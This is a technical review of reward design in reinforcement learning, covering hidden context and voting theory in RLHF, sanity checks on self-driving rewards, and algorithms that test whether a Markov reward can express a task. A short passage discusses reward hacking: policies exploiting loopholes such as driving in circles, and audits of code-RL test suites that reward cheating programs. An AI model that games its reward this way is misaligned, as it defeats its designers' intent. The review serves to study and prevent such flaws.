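They call anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". In this example it is income, but it could also be the labeller's instructions or mood. They prove that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average share of comparisons a response wins.

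This can contradict the majority even without a cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the fitted reward puts red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both alternatives. A reward that agrees with every majority exists here, but this fitting procedure doesn't choose it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result needs unrestricted reward functions, and that a reward linear in fixed features can't implement the Borda count.

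The designer can change the fitting procedure. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives linear programs whose solutions agree with the majority ranking when there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, any solution meets this condition because there is no majority ranking to agree with. The designer therefore has to check for cycles separately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a detector for hidden context. Their reward model gives each response a mean score and a variance, and they calculate r², the share of the total variation that differences between the means explain. They tried it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53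 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined labels, but the first version's value for the combined labels, 0.53, is the same as the second's for harmlessness alone. A designer therefore can't rely on a fixed threshold and needs a comparison with cleaner data.

The variance is also useful in training. An ordinary reward model fitted to the mixed labels preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13% in the second version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

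### Doing without a single score

Cycles are an obstacle only if each response must have one score. A designer can instead train a model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one people prefer, which can represent any set of proportions. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, uses such a model to search for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In the 2/3 loop, that policy gives A, B and C equally often and wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy always gives the response that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and otherwise mixes several.

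Nash learning solves the problem of cycles but not that of hidden context. The equilibrium would still leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer it left out and the method does not account for how much the others lose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning alongside personalised models and other methods that make the rule for combining people's preferences more explicit.

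In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why ordinary RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many principles of voting theory. They defend it by showing that it does respect majorities under conditions they consider mild. According to Dong and colleagues, this result assumes that a single person labels each pair.

The Borda count helps explain why this assumption matters. With one label for every pair, a response's Borda count depends only on how many others it beats. If the labels contain no cycle, ranking responses by number of wins reproduces the labels exactly. In the colour example, labels that matched the three majorities would give blue two wins, red one and green none. But each label in such a dataset comes from one person, and if that person is a random member of the group, the label for blue against red has a two-in-five chance of contradicting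 the group's majority.

### What data the cycle test needs

One label per pair is also too few for the log-odds test, because every observed proportion is then 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The test needs several independent labels for every pair in the loop. It also needs at least three responses to the same prompt, because two responses cannot form a loop.

The number of labels needed depends on how strong the loop is. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2/3 loop at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs about 25 labels per pair. If each response beats the next with probability 0.55, the number rises to about 260. Ten responses form 120 triples, and some of their sums will look too large by chance, so the designer also needs a stricter threshold or more labels.

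Recording who gave each label, and under what instructions, lets the designer repeat the test within each group of labellers. If the loops disappear, the reward model can take the group as an input, which works like storing the first answer in the two-answer example. The designer must then decide which group's reward to use for each user. If a loop remains when one person judges the same pairs many times, adding the labeller's identity won't remove it, and no single score can match that person's choices.

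## Sanity checks for hand-written reward functions, from 2021

Designers often write a reward by hand, with no human comparisons that could contradict it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) proposed eight quick checks that can still expose a bad reward, and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Most of the checks require only some arithmetic and a clear idea of which drives are better than others.

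### Eight checks and what they need

| Check | Problem | What the designer needs | Before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | The reward | Yes |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | The reward | Yes |
| Missing attributes | No term covers some outcome that matters | The reward and a list of outcomes that matter | Yes |
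| Incomplete description | The designer hasn't stated the full reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | The written specification | Yes |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trajectory gets a higher return | Human judgements of trajectories | Yes |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse gets a higher return than a safe option | Human judgements of acceptable risk | Yes |
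| Loopholes | A trained policy behaves badly because the reward encourages it | A trained policy | No |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the trained policies looked good | The history of the design | No |

Knox and colleagues treat redundancy, trial and error, and incomplete descriptions as warnings, and the other five problems as flaws. Their 2021 preprint also classed missing attributes as a warning.

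Designers can do part of the loophole check before training a policy. A common loophole is driving in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. To check for this, they can write down one trajectory with the circles and one without, and compare their returns. Training a policy is mainly useful for finding loopholes that nobody has thought of.

### How many crashes a reward permits

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts about 2 points for a crash that leaves the lane. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes earns about 501 points and the parked car earns 0, so the reward function ranks a guaranteed crash above not driving.

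The risk check can find problems in rewards that pass this test. Let p be the probability of a crash on each trip. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when

$$(1-p)\,G(\text{success}) + p\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{parked}),$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{parked})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}.$$

This is the reward's indifference point. At any lower crash probability, the reward ranks driving above staying parked.

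The survey includes a reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, a crash happens after 2 seconds, and a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
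| Parked | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Crash | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

The indifference point is therefore a crash probability of 1.8/10.9, or about 0.165, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, and the crashed attempt adds half a crossing. Each crossing is about 0.02 km long, so the car travels 5.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision.

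The indifference point depends on details that papers often omit. Isele and colleagues set the time limit at 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. The parked car's return is then −3, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point rises to about 0.35. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, and including the original discount factor of 0.99 lowers the indifference point for the 20-second limit from 0.165 to about 0.13, which is still far too high for a real car.

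### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely and had to write to the authors about nine, because those papers did not fully describe the problem.

Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. For example, some rewards penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Shaping is safe if the extra rewards are differences of potentials, because these cancel along a path. But eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. One team did notice that its reward led its cars to stay in the middle of the track.

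Nine of the ten reward functions could be used to compare crashing with staying parked, and seven of those nine ranked crashing higher. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate.

These calculations use assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The other rewards were for research, mostly in simulators, so the survey doesn't show what companies use on public roads. But the safety gap is so large that more accurate assumptions probably wouldn't close it.

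### What a failed check shows

A failed check shows that one particular reward is wrong, not that the signal class contains no suitable reward. In the intersection example, the designer could fix the risk tolerance by changing only the collision penalty. The survey's figures imply that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, and matching that rate would require raising the penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

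Designers have a practical reason to avoid such a large penalty, because an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then a temporary training aid, and the objective stays the same.

Missing attributes are harder to interpret. All ten rewards lacked at least one attribute on Knox and colleagues' list, which includes legality, fuel use and passenger experience. Some omissions are easy to repair. A designer who forgot about passenger comfort can add a penalty for sudden changes in acceleration, which a car can measure.

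Other quantities are unavailable to the car. If the car has to stop some distance from a pharmacy, this matters much more to a passenger who needs urgent medicine than to one who wants a snack, but the car's sensors may record the same trip in both cases. Any reward based on that record would then be the same for both trips, as with the diamond and the picture of one. Choosing better weights won't fix this, but letting passengers tell the car that a trip is urgent would.

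A reward can also include the right attributes but combine them in the wrong way. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and Knox and colleagues point out that a weighted sum may not work if success means reaching the destination *and* avoiding a collision. Suppose a trip should score 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. If the reward has one term for arriving and another for avoiding collisions, then

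$$G(\text{both}) + G(\text{neither}) = G(\text{arrival only}) + G(\text{no collision only}),$$

because each term appears once on each side. The objective would require 1 + 0 = 0 + 0, so no choice of weights can express it. Adding a third term for meeting both conditions solves the problem. Unlike the eight checks, this argument rules out every reward in the class.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

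Eight of the teams in the survey told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and repeated this until satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their most recent reward this way.

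Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the objective exactly, so a designer who fails has chosen a bad reward when a good one was available.

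Thirty people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it performed as well as the best policy for the simple reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

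The main cause was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that returns add up over time. One participant chose these numbers:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent can collect 0.3 on most steps there without risking the penalties for becoming thirsty on the way to the food. 83% of participants reasoned about states in this way, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward.

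A reward that works with one algorithm or setting may also fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. Chance variation between training runs could explain only part of this, because in 1,000 further runs at each setting, agents trained on one reward averaged at least four times as many steps without hunger at 0.8 as at 0.99.

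They also report that 15 of 22 participants "overfit" their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This is weaker evidence. It means only that a reward the participant had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The final choice may still have been better for the algorithm the participant was using.

Knox and colleagues accept that watching trained agents can still help a designer tune a separate shaping term or realise that the objective itself was wrong. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

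### Scoring a reward's ranking

The preference check compares two trajectories at a time and gives a yes-or-no answer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, and the designer counts the pairs on which the reward agrees (P) and disagrees (Q). If there are no ties, the coefficient is

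$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Suppose a reward gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so it scores higher than staying parked. A person would probably choose to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

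The example also shows two weaknesses of the score. It gives every pair equal weight, even though the one disagreement here concerns a 10% chance of crashing. It also depends on which options the designer includes, since the other three would have given a perfect score of 1 without the risky policy. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend including trajectories with clearly different kinds of behaviour.

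In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water task. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but not that a real expert's ranking would be right.

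In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements from one of the authors. Eleven other practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time otherwise. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups had only six and five people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

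The study assumes that the eight features are sufficient to represent the objective. In practice, a designer who gets a low score may not know whether the weights are wrong or a feature is missing. When the reward function is a weighted sum, the linear program of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can help. If it finds weights that agree with every comparison, the designer only needs to change the weights.

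*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter reward functions for a racing game, but reports that it predicted which agents people would prefer only once there were enough comparisons. The main experiments collected at most 40 comparisons, so the filter probably helped little.

### Automating the review

Some recent tools automate parts of this review. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues includes a form of the missing-attribute check, because its language models must identify which objectives are measurable. But the same researchers also found that giving a language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better a reward function than giving it no description. A model's fluent account of what a reward should do is therefore weak evidence that the code does it.

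*HERALD* (2026) automates a test similar to the preference check for models that search for information and cite sources. It pairs acceptable responses with versions that break a rule, and tests whether the reward scores the violation higher before anyone trains a policy. This can expose cases where one term cancels another, such as when the reward gained by searching less outweighs the penalty for cheating. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) applies a similar idea to learned rewards, which designers can't check by reading a formula. An AI system proposes possible flaws, tests whether the reward model favours them and refines the most promising ones. This method showed that a strong open reward model sometimes preferred answers with made-up details or unnecessary spaces.

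Designers probably shouldn't rely on a language model's verdict alone, because models often make mistakes in a related task, reviewing the tests that reward AI-written programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether new tests would block known ways of cheating. Of the "yes" verdicts that could be settled by running the code, only 31 of 61 were right. Of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result, 65 wrongly rejected the correct program. Checks that run code can do better. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that an audit before training predicted fairly well where a test suite would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).

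## An algorithm that decides whether a reward can express a task, 2021

In 2021, Abel and colleagues published an algorithm that takes a designer's task and a model of the environment, and either returns a Markov reward that expresses the task or reports that no Markov reward can. By contrast, a failed check on a hand-written reward usually shows only that that reward is wrong.

### Three ways to state a task

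Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, to whom she can send only rewards. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- A *set of acceptable policies* divides all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state) into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- An *ordering of policies* ranks some policies above others, and can leave the rest unranked.
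- An *ordering of trajectories* ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. It can state tasks such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least reach a halfway point in under twenty".

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest expected return. A looser criterion lets acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. A reward expresses an ordering if the returns agree with every comparison in it.

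Alice could instead name a single best policy, but Bob wouldn't learn from it how bad the alternatives are. In a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, he wouldn't learn that walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The question of expressibility would also be trivial, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. One such reward gives 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action.

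### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward can fail to express a task when several policies are acceptable. Suppose an agent in a grid world should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If a Markov reward makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every square. An agent that goes left in some squares and up in others is therefore also optimal, although the designer wants it to keep to one direction.

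Skalse and Abate turn this into a general test. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some Markov reward if and only if the designer can describe the set by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. Going all the way round a grid in either direction fails this test because, as Abel and colleagues explain, whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going. Requiring random behaviour fails too, since no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

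The smallest example is the exclusive-or task, which has two states and two actions and requires the agent to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, starting in the left one, and switches the light on or off each time it enters. The designer wants the robot to choose "on" in one room and "off" in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which. The table shows how often each policy takes each action, with later visits discounted at γ = 0.9. For example, the total for the left room is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26.

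| Policy (left, right) | Acceptable? | Left, on | Left, off | Right, on | Right, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | yes | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| off, on | yes | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| on, on | no | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| off, off | no | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The two acceptable rows add up to 5.26, 5.26, 4.74 and 4.74, and so do the two unacceptable rows. A policy's expected return J is the sum of these visits multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so for any four rewards

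$$J(\text{on, off}) + J(\text{off, on}) = J(\text{on, on}) + J(\text{off, off}).$$

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. This is the same contradiction as in the two-answer example, with rooms in place of turns. Abel and colleagues show that the task is inexpressible whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar exclusive-or ordering that reward machines and temporal logic can express. But when both the environment and the policies are deterministic, a temporal logic formula can only sort policies into two groups, so it can't express a ranking of three.

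### From a task to a linear program

The algorithm starts with the quantities in the table, the discounted visits of a policy π to each state s and action a:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \dots$$

Here Pₜ(s,a) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at step t.

The expected return under a reward R is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

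The algorithm can calculate the visits from the model of the environment, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in those rewards, and linear programming can solve large systems of such inequalities efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these policies the "fringe".
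2. Compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, return those rewards, and otherwise report that none exist.

Maximising a margin rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it requires a cap on the rewards to keep the margin finite. The same is true of Ng and Russell's method for inferring rewards.

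Suppose the designer wants the robot to switch on both lights. The fringe consists of "on, off" and "off, on". Let x be how much more reward the robot gets for "on" than for "off" in the left room, and y the same difference in the right room. The inequalities are

$$5.26\,x \geq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad 4.74\,y \geq \varepsilon.$$

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, neither x nor y can exceed 1, so the largest possible margin is 4.74. A reward of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" achieves it.

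The program never mentions "off, off", which is also unacceptable. It doesn't need to, because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If the agent starts from an unacceptable policy, this path has to cross the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy therefore scores no higher than some fringe policy, which scores below every acceptable one. With 20 states and 4 actions, each acceptable policy has at most 60 neighbours in the fringe, compared with about 10¹² policies in total. (The proof by Abel and colleagues gives a smaller bound that leaves out the number of states, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.)

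Designers can use the same argument as a test by hand. If they can't get from one acceptable policy to another by changing the action in one state at a time without leaving the acceptable set, no Markov reward expresses the set, even under the looser criterion. In the example with one light, changing "on, off" into "off, on" requires passing through "on, on" or "off, off", neither of which is acceptable. The set of four policies that always move in the same direction can't be expressed for the same reason.

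The algorithm needs one inequality for each comparison in an ordering of policies. For an ordering of trajectories, it counts the visits within each trajectory, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

### What a failure proves

If the algorithm finds no reward, the theory of linear inequalities guarantees that some mixture of acceptable policies has exactly the same average visits as a mixture that includes unacceptable ones. To follow a mixture, the agent picks a policy at random at the start and keeps to it. In the two-room example, tossing a coin between "on, off" and "off, on" gives the same average visits as tossing a coin between "on, on" and "off, off", so every Markov reward must give these two mixtures the same expected return. Linear-programming solvers can usually also return the weights of the mixtures, so the designer can see which policies conflict.

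*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, under the looser criterion, a suitable reward exists if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies makes the same visits as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Under the stricter criterion, there must also be no match when the second mixture includes acceptable policies alongside unacceptable ones. This is why the goal "at least one A" in the two-answer example meets only the looser criterion.

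When the algorithm finds no reward that expresses the task, the most useful response is often to change the description of the state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the algorithm to detect when that description may be insufficient. If the robot's state included what it did in the other room, a Markov reward function could reward it for doing the opposite. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Abel, Barreto and colleagues give a simple procedure in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022) that resolves the exclusive-or case by constructing extra state.

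Some failures are false alarms that occur because an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Miura excludes such tasks as inconsistent. A designer can find these pairs by comparing the policies' visits before running the linear program, and then accept or reject both policies in each pair.

### Random tasks and a grid world

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, using 200 sets for each data point. The environments usually had four states, three actions and random transition probabilities, and each set usually contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Larger sets were expressible less often, and many sets that failed the stricter criterion passed the looser one.

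In the clearest trend, sets were less likely to be expressible when their policies were more dissimilar. The one-state-at-a-time test helps explain this, since policies that differ in many states are less likely to be linked by other acceptable policies.

The results show that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to specially constructed examples. But designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the experiment can't show how often their real goals are inexpressible. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

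They then tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm produces. The environment was a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire tried to move in a safe sideways direction and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes each, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies when trained on the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour on average.

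The usual reward encourages less caution, so this difference isn't a fault in it. The algorithm's reward also had an advantage, because Abel and colleagues had built it from a complete description of the right behaviour. A designer who can list every acceptable policy could run one of them instead of training. The algorithm therefore seems most useful on a small model of a larger task, where a failure may show that the state lacks information the larger task also needs.

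### Where the test stops working

The algorithm requires a finite environment. For tasks stated in terms of policies, it also requires the transition probabilities, which designers often have to estimate. A large margin keeps small errors in the resulting visits from reversing the ranking.

Abel and colleagues prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the task can take exponentially long to write down. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹², and a complete ordering would have to rank them all. Even a simple task can have a huge set of acceptable policies. If the designer cares about what the agent does in only five of the 20 states, the agent can take any action in the other 15, so about a billion policies are acceptable. Abel and Ho note that researchers have so far given little attention to how long preferences take to describe.

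The test by Skalse and Abate avoids this problem for some tasks. A designer who can list the allowed actions in each state doesn't need to list policies, because a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for others expresses the task. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to write this reward either.

Restricting the rewards to a few values also makes the problem harder. Abel and colleagues prove it is NP-hard to decide whether rewards of only 0 and 1, given for arriving in a state, can satisfy a list of comparisons between policies. No known algorithm solves every instance of this problem in polynomial time.

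Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The agent makes one choice and then arrives at random in one of several final states. Each statement X in the puzzle has two final states, "X" and "not X", and an action that leads to each half the time. The designer requires this action to be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. A clause such as "X or Y or Z" becomes an action that leads to those three states with equal probability and must be better than a guaranteed 0. Suitable rewards exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Allowing any real number as a reward avoids this difficulty.

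If the designer isn't sure which of several environments the agent will inhabit, the algorithm can combine the inequalities for all of them into one program. But a task that is expressible in each environment may have no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose an agent starts at random in room 1 or room 2, and should press the red button in room 1 and the blue button in room 2. In one building, red keeps the agent where it is and blue moves it to the other room, while in another the effects are reversed. If the reward depends only on the room, the first building requires a higher reward for room 1 and the second a higher reward for room 2.

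Abel and colleagues prove the general result with this example, which relies on the reward ignoring actions. A reward of 1 for pressing the right button in each room would work in both buildings. They suspect similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but didn't prove it.

### Using several rewards at once

Miura asks what a designer can express with several Markov rewards, where a policy is acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a set minimum. Two rewards are enough to express the task with the robot and the lights. One gives 1 each time the robot chooses "on", with a minimum return of 2. The other gives −1 each time, with a minimum return of −8. The discounted number of "on" choices must therefore be between 2 and 8, so "on, off" (5.26) and "off, on" (4.74) are acceptable, while "on, on" (10) and "off, off" (0) are not.

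Miura proves that enough rewards of this kind can express any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy makes the same visits as an unacceptable one. The visits of a deterministic policy are never a mixture of the visits of policies that behave differently, so for each unacceptable policy, some reward and minimum will rule it out and keep every acceptable one. The proof may use a separate reward for each unacceptable policy, which could require about 10¹² rewards in the environment with 20 states. Fewer are sometimes enough, but Miura doesn't provide an algorithm for finding them.

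The guarantee also doesn't cover policies that act at random, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train. A robot that tosses a coin every time it enters a room has a discounted "on" count of 5, so it meets both minimums without doing what the designer wants. Other rewards or minimums can't exclude it, because its average visits equal those of an even mixture of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any minimum that they both meet.

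*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies another way to use several rewards, which is to rank them by priority. The second reward matters only when two policies tie on the first, so a designer can put safety before speed. But priorities don't help with the exclusive-or task. If both acceptable policies ranked above both unacceptable ones, the sum of the acceptable policies' returns would have to rank above the sum of the unacceptable policies' returns, and the two sums are equal for every reward.

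Priorities add nothing when the designer ranks only a finite number of policies, because one combined reward that gives the top priority a large enough weight produces the same ranking. They can matter when the ranking also covers the infinitely many policies that act at random, because the gaps in safety between those policies can be arbitrarily small, and no fixed weight is then large enough.

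## Which kinds of goal scalar rewards exclude, from 2021

The linear program of Abel, Dabney and colleagues tests one task in one environment. A designer may also want to know which kinds of goal a scalar reward, meaning a single number, cannot express. According to the reward hypothesis, a scalar reward can express every kind of goal.

### The claim that reward is enough

Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004 and applied it to "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their example, an agent gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company. They also wrote that a single number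 can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that many goals involve several aims that no weighted sum can balance correctly. They also pointed out that an agent that receives only the sum can't adapt when priorities change. Suppose a delivery robot receives 7 points, made up of 9 for speed and −2 for noise. If its owner later cares more about noise, the robot has no record of which actions were noisy, as it would if it had received the two numbers separately.

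Some of their other arguments are weaker. They note that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry, and conclude that no single objective explains its behaviour. But a scalar reward can give food a higher value during hunger if the state includes hunger. They also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses up all available resources to make paperclips. That danger comes from leaving something important out of the reward, which a designer can also do with a list of rewards.

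### Four rules for preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues identified the exact conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal by the designer's preferences between histories (records of what happened) and between lotteries (which give each of several histories some probability). In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number, called utility, if and only if the preferences obey four axioms.

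| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Promote justice and happiness, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Follow the majority when its preferences form a cycle |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Make as many taxi trips as possible within a limit on average energy use |
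| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Avoid any chance of a fatal accident, and only then save time |

To see why the taxi goal violates independence, suppose the limit is an average of 10 units of energy a day. A careful plan makes 8 trips a day using 10 units, and a fast plan makes 12 trips using 14 units. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the careful plan is better. Now suppose that, under either plan, the taxi spends a random half of its days in the garage, using no energy. The careful plan then averages 4 trips and 5 units, and the fast plan averages 6 trips and 7 units. Both are within the limit, so the fast plan is better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals with constraints on averages don't fit the reward hypothesis.

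Let A be a quick, safe trip, B a slow, safe trip and C a fatal accident. The continuity axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But if the designer accepts no risk of death, any mixture with some chance of C is worse than B, and a mixture with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B.

### A fifth rule, about time

If preferences obey the four axioms, a designer can always turn them into a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for each step t after history h is the increase in utility that the step brings:

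$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These increases add up to the utility of the complete history. This supports a common reply to counterexamples, that the reward works once the state includes enough of the past. But including more of the past doesn't help with goals that break one of the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues also note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

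A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it states that adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

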